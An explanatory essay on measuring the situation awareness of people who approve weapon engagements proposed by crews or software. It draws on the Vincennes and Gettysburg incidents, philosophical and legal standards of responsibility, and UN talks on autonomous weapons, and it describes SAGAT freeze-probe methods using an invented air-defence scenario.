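# Measuring what weapon operators know: situation awareness scores as evidence of responsibility

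## What is situation awareness, and what does an engagement approver need to be aware of?

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what will happen next. The term comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Researchers apply it to people who must make decisions as a situation changes, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and military commanders. They often measure it by asking operators questions during a simulated task and checking the answers against the true state of the simulation.

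Armed forces also use the term when something has gone wrong. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg, defending a carrier group against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi movement, fired at two American F/A-18 fighters and shot one of them down. Navy investigators concluded that the ship's commanding officer "had low situational awareness" and that the decision to shoot was wrong, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. No one had measured what the captain knew during the battle, so investigators inferred it afterwards and used the inference in judging the captain's conduct. Whether a measurement would be better evidence depends first on what the term covers and on what the person who approves an attack has to know.

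### Three levels of awareness

Most researchers use the three-level model that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995. At Level 1, perception, the person takes in the relevant elements of the situation, such as an aircraft's position and speed. At Level 2, comprehension, the person combines those elements and works out what they mean for the task. At Level 3, projection, the person anticipates what the elements will do in the near future.

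*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) explains situation awareness to military testers using the example of an air traffic controller. The controller must perceive which aircraft are in the airspace and where, understand where each pilot intends to go and how the weather affects the flight, and project whether two courses will cross. The controller must keep updating this assessment as the aircraft move.

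The word "relevant" in the first level matters because good SA means knowing what the task requires, not everything about the situation, as Green and colleagues stress. A controller who cannot recall the colour of an airliner's tail can still have good SA. So nobody can judge a person's awareness until someone has listed what the job demands. Researchers usually make that list by interviewing experienced operators about their goals and decisions.

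Experience helps at every level. Skilled operators pick out the important items almost automatically, but Green and colleagues note that this efficiency can also lead operators to miss or misread something that contradicts their expectations. Operators may not notice that their awareness has slipped.

### Knowing, finding out and deciding

Endsley distinguishes SA, the state of knowledge a person holds in mind, from situation assessment, the process that produces it. Situation assessment includes scanning a display or asking a colleague.

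*Situation Awareness Measurement*, a review of methods for command and control by Salmon, Stanton and colleagues, describes two main rivals to Endsley's model. Smith and Hancock locate SA in the continuing exchange between a person and the world, so it includes both gathering information and the resulting knowledge. Bedny and Meister define it as a person's conscious, changing reflection on the situation. The choice of definition affects measurement, since researchers who treat SA as a product will ask what the operator knows, while those who treat it as a process will study how the operator gathers information. The review adopts Endsley's model because it is by far the most cited and most measurement techniques build on it, which are practical reasons that don't settle the theoretical dispute. Endsley's separation of knowledge from the process of acquiring it is still useful for judging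 someone who approved an attack, because "did not know" is a different complaint from "did not look", and a person can look hard and still misunderstand the situation.

Good awareness makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee one, so Green and colleagues advise testers not to infer awareness from performance alone. An approver who has misread every number on the screen may refuse an attack out of habit and spare an airliner, while one who understands the situation perfectly may still choose badly.

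### From the cockpit to the command centre

Research on SA began in military aviation, where the operator was typically a pilot reading instruments. It spread to air traffic control, driving and process plants, and then to command and control, where many people in different places share the work. Friendly fire added some urgency to studying SA in command and control. Salmon and colleagues cite figures for the 1991 Gulf War that attribute 35 of 146 American casualties and 9 of 24 British ones to friendly fire. They also mention the British Tornado jet that an American Patriot missile battery shot down in 2003, killing both crew. They suggest only that poor awareness may be behind such accidents, and casualty counts can't establish that it is.

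In command and control, it is also harder to say whose awareness counts. Endsley holds that a team has good SA when each member knows what their own responsibilities require, so the commander need not know everything the radar operator knows. Artman and Garbis, whose work Salmon and colleagues also review, go further and treat a team's awareness as spread across its members and their equipment. On that view, a test of one person measures only part of what the team knew, even though the weapon still needs one person's consent to fire.

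### The approver's job

An engagement approver is the person who must consent before a weapon engages a target that a crew or machine has proposed. The captain of the US cruiser Vincennes had this role on 3 July 1988. During a gunfight with Iranian small boats in the Persian Gulf, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard.

Fogarty's (1988) *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* reconstructed the sequence of events for the US military, and two senior commanders added assessments. According to one of them, General George Crist, seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. He also said that Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision and had less than a minute to make it.

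By then the crew had already interpreted much of the information. An operator had picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian military aircraft and announced an F-14 fighter, and the ship's computers kept that label from then on. Rogers's large screen showed the small boats, which he considered the more immediate danger. He heard about the air picture from an officer in whom he had great confidence. He did not usually consult the numerical readout for a track, because he thought his operators read it better than he could. By the time the aircraft came within ten miles, Rogers had heard that it was ignoring warnings, that its signal was military, and that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship.

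The ship's data tapes showed that the aircraft was climbing steadily, and Crist observed that a glance at the readout in front of the reporting officer would have shown the same. Rogers's belief about the altitude was therefore a level 1 error that he got from someone else.

An approver can also wait instead of approving or refusing. Rogers had asked for and received permission to fire at 20 miles, then held off because the aircraft was giving off no radar emissions to confirm the threat. Waiting gave him time to learn more, but the aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute, leaving less room for a defensive shot. Refusing is risky too. Liebhaber and Feher's *Air Threat Assessment* pairs the Vincennes with the USS Stark, an American frigate whose crew had failed to identify a real threat the year before.

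On the Vincennes, people made the identification. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that nobody had advertised the ship's Aegis combat system as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. Software can now do some of this work before the approver sees anything. Liebhaber and Feher describe an early algorithm that scores the threat from each radar track from 1 to 7 and ranks the tracks by priority. Its scores correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced Navy personnel. The proposed display showed only "High", "Medium" or "Low", because air-defence officers felt that a number would suggest more precision than the judgement had.

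A label of this kind changes what the approver needs to do. An approver who reads "High" has perceived the rating, but they comprehend the situation only if they also know what the rating is based on and whether it makes sense.

### Ninety seconds: an invented example

Suppose a warship is beneath a civil air corridor in a narrow strait. Software marks radar track 2207, 30 nautical miles away, as a high threat and recommends engaging it. The track has come from an airfield that both airliners and fighters use, it is heading for the ship, it has not answered two radio warnings, and it matches nothing in the flight schedule. The approver has 90 seconds to accept or refuse. Accepting launches a missile that nobody can recall. If the approver refuses or lets the time run out, the aircraft will be about 21 miles from the ship when the 90 seconds end, just outside the range at which the crew expects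 an attacker could launch a weapon.

Ninety seconds is longer than Rogers had to make his final decision. The table lists what the approver should know when the recommendation appears, and the true answers.

| Level | What the approver should know | True answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Altitude, and whether it is changing | 11,000 feet, climbing 1,500 feet a minute |
| Perceive | Heading and speed | Towards the ship at 360 knots |
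| Perceive | Identification signal | A civil code, with no military reply |
| Comprehend | Whether the track is in the civil air corridor | Yes, four miles off the centreline of a corridor 20 miles wide |
| Comprehend | Whether its behaviour is hostile | No, it is a late airliner whose pilots are not monitoring the warning frequency |
| Project | Where it will be in a minute | 24 miles away, at about 12,500 feet |
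| Project | What else the weapon could hit | A second airliner, eight miles behind the first |

The list follows what experienced crews check. Liebhaber and Feher identified 18 cues that US Navy air-defence personnel use to judge an aircraft. Each person typically consulted between 6 and 13 of them. The six that carried the most weight were the aircraft's origin, its identification signal, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to an air lane and radar emissions. Most of these cues are things to perceive, but one of the lesser cues, how close the aircraft will pass to the ship if neither changes course, is a projection.

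Even the simple entries can be wrong in ways the screen doesn't show. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply. On the Vincennes, the operator had to move the system's listening range by hand to follow a track, and Crowe thought it possible that the military reply came from a different aircraft near the airfield. On the Gettysburg, the system was faulty and the crew on watch did not know it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the returning fighters appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and that investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the ship's identification and data links were working. An approver therefore has to know something about the state of the equipment as well as the aircraft it tracks.

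An operator can perceive a fact correctly and still misunderstand what it means. Rogers knew that Flight 655 was three or four miles from the centreline of its corridor, and found this suspicious because, in his experience, airliners kept close to the middle. But the corridor was 20 miles wide, so the aircraft was well inside it. A crew member on his ship had also checked the published timetable and found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

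Correct information also does not always change a person's mind. Liebhaber and Feher describe personnel who first guessed an aircraft's type and then compared the cues with that guess. When a cue did not fit, the researchers saw no sign that anyone switched to another guess. People fitted the cue into their original guess, and in about 36% of such cases they offered an explanation, such as a motive the pilot might have. An approver who first guesses that track 2207 is an attacker could correctly see that it is climbing and decide that the pilot is gaining height for a dive.

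Some of the uncertainty is in the situation itself, because nothing on the approver's screen proves that track 2207 is an airliner. Crowe argued that a position inside an air corridor is weak evidence, since an attacker might choose to hide there, and that a hostile aircraft can send a civil code too. In 90 seconds, the approver can reasonably grasp that the climb, the civil code and the corridor together point towards an airliner, and that the software's case for an attack rests largely on silence and a missing timetable entry. How much of this a person must understand before they are answerable for the result is a moral and legal question that can't be answered from the list alone.

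Crowe defended the captain's decision to fire on Flight 655 as the only prudent one "given what was in his mind at the time". The ship's tapes preserved radar data and the operators' console actions, but investigators had to rely largely on testimony to learn what the captain was thinking.

The records for track 2207 would have the same gap. Suppose two approvers on different ships each press "approve" with 40 seconds left. The first has heard a crew member shout that the aircraft is diving, and believes it. The second has read the data correctly and suspects an airliner, but approves anyway because the software has been right all week. Each ship's log shows the track number, the recommendation, the approval and the time to the second, but has no field for what the approver understood.

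## How much must a person understand to be answerable for approving an attack?

Suppose track 2207 is an airliner in both cases, and each ship's missile destroys it. The ships' logs match, but most people would judge the misinformed approver, who believed the shout about a dive, differently from the suspicious approver, who thought the track was probably an airliner.

A person is answerable for an act when others may properly ask them to justify it, and may blame or punish them if the justification fails. Philosophers and lawyers have given several answers to how much a person must know to be answerable, and an investigator would need to measure something different for each.

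### What a person must be aware of

Philosophers usually set two conditions on moral responsibility. The control condition concerns how freely a person acted, and the epistemic condition concerns what the person knew or was aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains the second with the case of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. It seems that John is to blame only if he was aware of the act, its consequences, its wrongness and the alternatives to it.

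To be aware of an act, a person must be aware of it under a description that matters. If John mistakes the treadmill's start button for a light switch, he knows that he is pressing a button but not that he is starting a treadmill. An approver always knows that they are consenting to the engagement of a track, but they may not know what the track is. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes did not know that he was firing on an airliner.

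Philosophers disagree about how specific a person's beliefs about the consequences must be. Some hold that John must have believed that Mary might break her arm, others that he need only have believed that someone might get hurt. An approver who knows that a missile can stray, but has not noticed the second airliner eight miles behind track 2207, meets only the looser requirement. Many writers ask only that the consequence be reasonably foreseeable, which depends partly on what the person should have seen.

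Philosophers disagree more deeply about whether a person must be aware that an act is wrong. Some hold that John must believe that what he is doing is wrong. Others hold that he need only be aware of the features that make it wrong, such as the harm to Mary, whatever he thinks of them morally. An approver who knows that the aircraft is full of civilians and is threatening nobody has all the awareness the second view requires, even if they never think of the attack as wrong.

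The last requirement is awareness of alternatives. Neil Levy argues we can blame people only if they believed they had other options and understood what those options meant. Carolina Sartorio disagrees. She thinks people can be blameworthy even if they believed they had no other option, as long as that belief played no part in their decision. An approver's obvious alternative is to refuse, but some approvers may not think they are allowed to.

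Philosophers also disagree about whether the belief must be reasonable, or even true. Gideon Rosen describes a man named Dorfman who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he did not strictly know that the powder was arsenic, but he is no less guilty. Some conclude that true belief is enough, while others insist that the belief be reasonable. Ishtiyaque Haji holds that the belief need not even be true, because blame depends on whether people believe they are doing wrong.

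Haji's view poses a problem for using SA scores as evidence. Suppose the wreckage shows that track 2207 was a fighter. The suspicious approver, who thought it was probably an airliner and fired anyway, may still deserve blame. But scoring the approver's answer against the true situation would mark it wrong and record poor awareness. An investigator would have to know both what the approver answered and whether the answer was right.

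Philosophers also disagree about whether the awareness must be conscious. Some say a person must have the relevant belief in mind at the moment of acting. Others accept stored belief, which a person holds without currently thinking about it. They point to a babysitter who forgets that an infant has an allergy and feeds it the wrong food. The babysitter seems blameworthy, even though they weren't thinking about the allergy at the time. They also object that if only conscious belief counted, people could escape blame by taking care not to think about what they were doing.

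This dispute matters in practice because an approver with ninety seconds to decide has little time for conscious thought. The approver may have learned in training that the air corridor is 20 miles wide but not think of it in that time. Asking about the corridor would not show whether the approver was already thinking of its width or recalled it only when asked, because the question itself brings the answer to mind.

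Most philosophers add that ignorance is no excuse when it is the person's own fault, as when John has ignored a warning sign above the button.

### A sleeping passenger

Philosophers argue from cases like John's, relying on what seems right to them. Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi, in *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, checked whether other people have the same reaction. They analysed answers from 1,070 people recruited online, who each read a few sentences about a full train. A person on crutches with a broken leg gets on, and a passenger stays seated. Depending on the version, the passenger is awake or asleep, and is either "Alex" or "you".

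Each participant then rated one of three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the passenger ought to give up the seat, is worthy of blame for keeping it, or is worthy of forgiveness. The two states of awareness, two passengers and three statements made 12 combinations, with an average of about 90 participants each. Participants saw only one version, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another.

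Participants mostly agreed that the passenger ought to give up the seat, even when the passenger was asleep. But they most often agreed with blaming the passenger who was awake and disagreed with blaming the one who was asleep, whom they were also more willing to forgive. Whether the passenger was Alex or the participant made no significant difference to blame. So ordinary people can think that someone failed to do what they ought to have done, yet not blame them because they did not know the facts.

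This case is very different from approving an attack. A sleeping passenger is aware of nothing, whereas an approver is awake and usually knows some of the facts and is wrong about others. The experiment had no version in which Alex glanced up and misread the situation. One reviewer of the paper objected that sleep also leaves the passenger unable to stand up. Kissinger-Knox and colleagues replied that participants still thought the sleeper ought to give up the seat, and that the inability came from being asleep. That reply is fair, but because sleep causes both the ignorance and the inability, the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

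A passenger also has no duty to stay awake, while an approver's job is to know what is going on. Only a seat was at stake, and any harm the passenger did came from doing nothing. Perhaps the biggest difference is that the researchers told participants exactly what the passenger knew, but after a real attack, what the approver knew is usually in dispute.

### Actual knowledge in criminal law

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person is normally criminally liable only for acts committed "with intent and knowledge". A person has knowledge if they are aware of the relevant circumstance, or realise that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A person intends an act if they mean to do it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events.

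For a charge of deliberately attacking civilians, the relevant circumstance is that the people aboard track 2207 are civilians. The misinformed approver was not aware of this. The suspicious approver only suspected it, which is probably not enough either. In the 2014 case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeal judges read the words about consequences as requiring virtual certainty.

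Other courts have accepted a lower standard. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, and its trial judges held in 2003 that a reckless attack on civilians can count as wilful. Someone who suspects that the target is an airliner but fires because the software has been right all week is much closer to that description, and could therefore meet this standard but not a stricter court's.

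Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility "only if it negates the mental element required by the crime". The article does not say that the mistake must be reasonable, so if the misinformed approver honestly believed that a fighter was diving at the ship, the belief defeats the charge even if it was careless. An approver who believes that it is legal to shoot down airliners generally has no defence, because that is a mistake of law. The Statute therefore requires a person to understand the facts but not how the law classifies them, much like the philosophers who require only awareness of an act's harmful features.

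Article 28 of the Statute sets a lower standard for military commanders, who can be liable for subordinates' crimes that they "should have known" about. But that rule concerns a failure to control other people, and an approver who consents to a strike is making their own decision.

### What the approver should have found out

The law on conducting attacks demands more checking. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must not launch an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

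A UN protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. An approver with 90 seconds cannot send up a plane to look at track 2207. But the misinformed approver pressed the button with 40 seconds left, and reading the altitude takes two or three seconds. The belief that the track was diving would defeat a charge under the Rome Statute, but it would be a poor explanation of why nobody checked the altitude.

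Most of Article 57 concerns attacks that may affect civilians on land. For fighting at sea or in the air, the Protocol requires only "all reasonable precautions", a slightly weaker phrase. Failing to verify is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute, so an approver can breach the duty to do so without committing a war crime. The United States has ratified neither treaty, although its military's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

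Courts and military lawyers often judge such decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. In an early version of this test, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic in 1948 of unlawfully devastating northern Norway. Rendulic had expected a Soviet pursuit that never came, and the judges assessed his decision on conditions "as they appeared to the defendant at the time". The judges in the Galić case put more weight on diligence. They asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected.

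The reasonable-commander test combines the two kinds of question. The standard is what a competent person would have concluded in the approver's actual situation, with the same noise, time pressure and incoming reports. Admiral Crowe defended the captain of the Vincennes by pointing to what the captain actually believed. Under this test, it would also matter whether the captain made reasonable use of the information available when he relied on a trusted officer and didn't look at the readout. He may well have, since small boats were attacking and he had only about four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

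### What the UN talks expect operators to understand

None of these rules mentions software. Since 2017, a group of government experts has discussed weapons that choose their own targets. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiaries. Much of the argument has been about meaningful human control, the requirement that people understand and influence a weapon enough to remain responsible for its effects. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is impossible without such control.

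There is less agreement on what the phrase requires. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), from the German parliament's research service, lists five criteria: information about the system and an understanding of it, predictability, monitoring with the possibility of stepping in, effective means of intervention, and the attribution of responsibility. A person could understand the weapon perfectly and still lack control, because several of the criteria concern what the person is able to do.

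On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted by consensus a report containing elements of a possible future instrument covering weapons capable of finding and engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that the scope of this definition depends heavily on the word "capable". A weapon with both an approval mode and an automatic mode would seem to fall within the definition, while one that can never fire without a person's approval would seem to fall outside it, even if that person approves every attack.

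The GGE on LAWS softened its wording on understanding at a late stage. Under its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects in different circumstances. States were to do this through realistic simulations and by training operators and their chain of command. The draft also included understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily.

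The day before the report was adopted, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that "an understanding is difficult to ensure". The revised text would instead ensure that "it can be understood", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). In den Bosch used the same wording when he presented the adopted report the following week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

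The change of verb matters for an approver. If the requirement is that people understand a weapon, a test could show that a particular watch officer does not meet it. A requirement that the weapon can be understood covers only the weapon, its displays and its manuals, so a state could meet it even when nobody on watch understood the weapon. SA queries would still be relevant, because if trained crews keep misunderstanding a weapon in simulations, it is hard to maintain that people can understand it.

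Delegates also disagreed about the word "human". The December draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to put "human" before both nouns, but In den Bosch described the agreed requirement in September as "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations.

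The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, commented on the July draft in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It urged states to keep the draft's requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC considers predictability, reliability and realistic testing essential to meaningful human control.

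It also called for limiting these weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gives the example of a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but goes back to carrying civilians before the strike, a change that a tank does not undergo. The restriction, which negotiators had dropped from earlier drafts, would have reduced how much anyone needed to find out before an attack.

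The United States has resisted fixed standards of this sort. *Human Responsibility Retained* (Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes its position. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Pentagon policy requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which vary with the weapon and the mission. American officials argue that no single threshold could suit both a ship's defence against drones and a strike in a city, and that existing law demands judgement where it matters.

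"Good faith" concerns what an approver honestly believed, and "care" again raises the question of what they should have checked. Neither term specifies a fact the approver must know. Mako and Al-Thani are sympathetic to this flexibility but doubt that it works under heavy use. They cite reports that operators of Israel's Lavender targeting system in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike.

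The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work, but they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", so on 21 November states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Until then, an approver's legal duties come from the older rules.

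### What SA queries leave out

Researchers write SA queries about the situation the operator is watching, which includes much of what these tests require. Questions about altitude, the corridor and the second airliner all have correct answers in the simulation. Three other things an approver may need to know are normally missing from it.

An approver needs to know how reliable the software is. Suppose that, in trials over busy air corridors, three of every ten tracks that the software rated as high threats were airliners. An approver who can recite the altitude and speed of track 2207 but has never heard that error rate cannot tell how far to trust the rating, or whether accepting it counts as verification. Researchers could easily add a query about this to a situation awareness test, because the trial records would supply the answer.

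An operator's understanding of the legal and moral weight of the facts is harder to test. A simulation can establish that a second airliner is eight miles behind the first, but not whether the danger to it is excessive. Someone with legal training would have to judge that, and lawyers might disagree. Leaving this understanding out of the measurement is a serious omission for philosophers who think a wrongdoer must believe the act is wrong, but a minor one under Article 32, because ignorance of the law is seldom an excuse.

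Approvers also need to know that they may refuse. The ship's orders will usually determine whether they have that authority, so a query could test whether they know it. The query might still not reveal that an approver who knows the rule expects to be punished for refusing.

| Test | Perceive (level 1) | Comprehend (level 2) | Project (level 3) | What SA queries normally omit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
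| Epistemic condition | The facts that show what the act is | That this means firing on a probable airliner | That people may die | Belief that the act is wrong, on some views; belief that refusal is possible |
| Rome Statute, Articles 30 and 32 | Readings, as evidence of what the approver believed | Actual awareness that those aboard are civilians | Awareness that deaths will follow | Whether the approver suspected or was nearly certain |
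| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Readings the approver could feasibly have checked | Whether the target is military | Expected harm to civilians | Whether the software is reliable enough to count as verification; whether the harm is excessive; authority to cancel |
| Reasonable commander | Information available at the time | What a competent person would have concluded from it | What that person would have expected to happen | How far it was reasonable to trust the machine and the crew |
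| Meaningful human control | What the weapon is doing now | How the weapon works and where it fails | What it will do next | The machine's reliability; power to intervene |
| UN experts' 2026 elements | No fixed list of facts | That people can understand the weapon's use | That people can understand its likely effects | Whether this approver did understand; legal judgement |
| US "good faith human judgement and care" | No fixed list of facts | An honest judgement about the target | An honest judgement about the effects | Whether the approver took enough care |

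## How does freezing a simulation measure what an operator knows?

The two ships' logs record when each approver consented to the attack on track 2207, but not what either of them understood. In a simulator, an experimenter can stop the action and ask operators what they understand. Researchers call these questions a freeze probe. The most widely used version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley devised in the 1980s. Researchers at first used it mostly with fighter pilots. Her instructions for running it appear in Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), a volume of conference papers.

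### Deciding what to ask

The questions come from the list of the job's demands, which researchers usually draw up through a goal-directed task analysis. They arrange what experienced operators tell them in a hierarchy, with the operator's goals at the top, then the decisions each goal involves, then the information needed for each decision. Green and colleagues explain that a thorough analysis covers all three levels of awareness.

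One of an approver's goals might be to avoid shooting down civil aircraft. That means deciding whether track 2207 is an airliner. To decide, the approver must know its altitude and identification signal (level 1), judge whether these fit a civil flight in the corridor (level 2), and predict where the aircraft will go next (level 3).

Strater, Endsley and colleagues (2001), in *Measures of Platoon Leader Situation Awareness in Virtual Decision-Making Exercises*, did this for American infantry officers fighting in towns. Experienced infantrymen helped draw up the hierarchy of goals, which included the secondary goal of avoiding detection by the enemy. The researchers then turned the information requirements into SAGAT queries.

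The analysis takes a lot of time, and any gap in it carries over into the test. If the experts talk only about defending the ship, nobody will write a question about the second airliner behind track 2207, and an approver who never noticed it can still get a perfect score. Anyone who wants to use the scores as evidence of responsibility would also have to check the list of goals against the approver's legal duties.

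Suppose the simulation stops 30 seconds after the software recommends engaging track 2207, which is now 27 nautical miles away. Six of the queries might be these:

| Level | Query | True answer | Answers that count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the track's altitude? | 11,750 feet | Within 1,000 feet |
| 1 | Is it climbing, level or descending? | Climbing | Climbing |
| 2 | Is it inside a civil air corridor? | Yes | Yes |
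| 2 | Which does its behaviour fit best: an attack, a military patrol or a civil flight? | A civil flight | A civil flight |
| 3 | How far from the ship will it be in one minute? | 21 nautical miles | Within 2 nautical miles |
| 3 | If a missile fired now missed it, what else could the missile hit? | The airliner eight miles behind | That airliner |

The wording of a query can give information away. Asking about "the airliner behind track 2207" would reveal to the approver that there is one. The first query in the platoon leaders' test avoided this by asking them to mark the positions of friendly and enemy forces on a map. An air-defence test could likewise begin by asking the approver to mark every aircraft on a blank chart, then ask the other questions about each mark. An approver who leaves out the second airliner has shown, before any question mentions it, that they were unaware of it.

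### Stopping the action

Operators first practise with trial freezes, and Endsley found that three to five are usually enough for them to get used to the procedure. She tells them to do their task as they normally would and to treat the queries as secondary.

During the test, the freezes come at random times. In earlier studies, operators learned to predict freezes that always came at a particular time or event, and they could then prepare for them. Endsley's informal rule is to have no freezes in the first three to five minutes, so that operators can build a picture of the situation, and to keep freezes at least a minute apart.

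When the simulation stops, the displays go blank and the operators answer queries without talking to each other. If several people share the simulation, they all stop and restart together. There is rarely time for every query, so each freeze uses a random selection. Endsley asks operators to try even the queries that seem unimportant, because they may have missed something that makes a query important, such as an aircraft that has just appeared. They should guess if they are unsure, and may move on if they can't guess. After a fixed time the simulation resumes, whether or not they have finished.

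Freezing a simulation at random times is an inefficient way to study approvals. In a 15-minute scenario with a single 90-second recommendation and one freeze at a random point in the last 12 minutes, the freeze would fall within those 90 seconds in only one run out of eight. Collecting 30 answers to one query about the decision would take about 240 runs, even if that query came up at every freeze. A more practical design would put many recommendations in each session and freeze the simulation during only a few of them, so that the approver could not predict which.

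### Scoring the answers

The simulator's computer saves the true state of the simulation at each freeze, and the experimenter compares the operator's answers with it. Few people can give an aircraft's altitude to the foot, so Endsley recommends accepting any answer within a set tolerance of the true value. For example, she suggests that a pilot's estimate of ground speed might be acceptable within 10 miles an hour.

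The width of the band can determine whether an outdated answer counts as correct. An approver who read track 2207's altitude when the recommendation appeared, and has not looked since, will answer 11,000 feet. That answer is correct with a band of 1,000 feet but wrong with a band of 500.

The simulation computer can't supply the correct answer to some queries about what the situation means or what will happen next. For these, an experienced observer who can see all the information decides what a person with perfect knowledge would have said. Queries the operator leaves blank count as wrong, and the score leaves out any that weren't asked at that freeze.

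In the same volume as Endsley's instructions, the aviation researcher Charles Billings describes his colleague Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness matches the real situation exactly, attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could manage with the information available, and actual awareness is what the operator has. SAGAT compares actual awareness with the ideal, which is a demanding standard. If nothing on the approver's displays shows that the pilots of track 2207 are not monitoring the warning frequency, no approver could have known it, and a wrong answer is better evidence about the displays than about the approver. Lawyers applying the reasonable-commander test would want to compare the approver's answers with what was attainable, which requires a second answer key listing what a careful person could have worked out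 from the screen.

In a hypothetical session, the simulation stops three times. At each freeze the approver answers eight queries: four at level 1, two at level 2 and two at level 3.

| Level | Correct answers | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1: perceive | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| 2: comprehend | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| 3: project | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| All | 18 of 24 | 75% |

This approver reads the screen well and mostly understands it, but two times out of three fails to anticipate what will happen, which is a serious weakness in someone about to launch a missile. The total of 75% looks respectable despite this weakness because half the queries were at level 1. If half had been at level 3 and the approver had kept the same success rate at each level, the total would have been about 60%.

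Breaking the results down by query is more informative. When Strater and colleagues compared experienced and inexperienced officers over four simulated missions, the experienced officers were better at placing friendly and enemy forces on the map. They also better understood the enemy's strength and the threat it posed, while the inexperienced officers knew more about their own side's strength. The sample was small, and the researchers wanted further studies before anyone changed how officers train.

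Small samples are an even bigger problem when the subject is one person. With two correct answers out of six, the approver's true success rate at projection could plausibly be between about 10% and 70%. Endsley reports that 30 to 60 answers to each query have usually been enough for each design under test. With 20 correct answers out of 60, the range narrows to about 23% to 46%.

Researchers normally get such numbers by pooling answers from several people, because they want to compare equipment. Suppose that 40 approvers use a display that shows only "High", and another 40 use one that also lists the reasons for the rating. Each approver answers one query about where the track will be in a minute. 14 people in the first group get it right, compared with 25 in the second. A chi-square test, which compares counts like these, gives a value of about 6.05. If the displays were equally good, a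 gap at least this large would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. The result is reasonable evidence that the second display helps people to project, but it is very little evidence about any one of the 80 approvers, because each answered only once.

### True, false and how sure

A SAGAT score also doesn't show whether an operator guessed a correct answer or was certain of a wrong one. *Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* (McGuinness, 2004) describes a variant for command and control that addresses both problems. The operator reads a statement about the situation, such as "Track 2207 is descending", marks it true or false, and then rates their confidence from very low to very high.

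Half the statements are true and half are false. Convincing false ones are hard to write, because adding "not" to a true statement is often obvious. McGuinness's team showed draft statements to people who knew nothing about the scenario and rewrote any whose wording gave the answer away. A German analyst then checked that non-native English speakers would understand them, and an intelligence specialist judged whether each one mattered to the operation.

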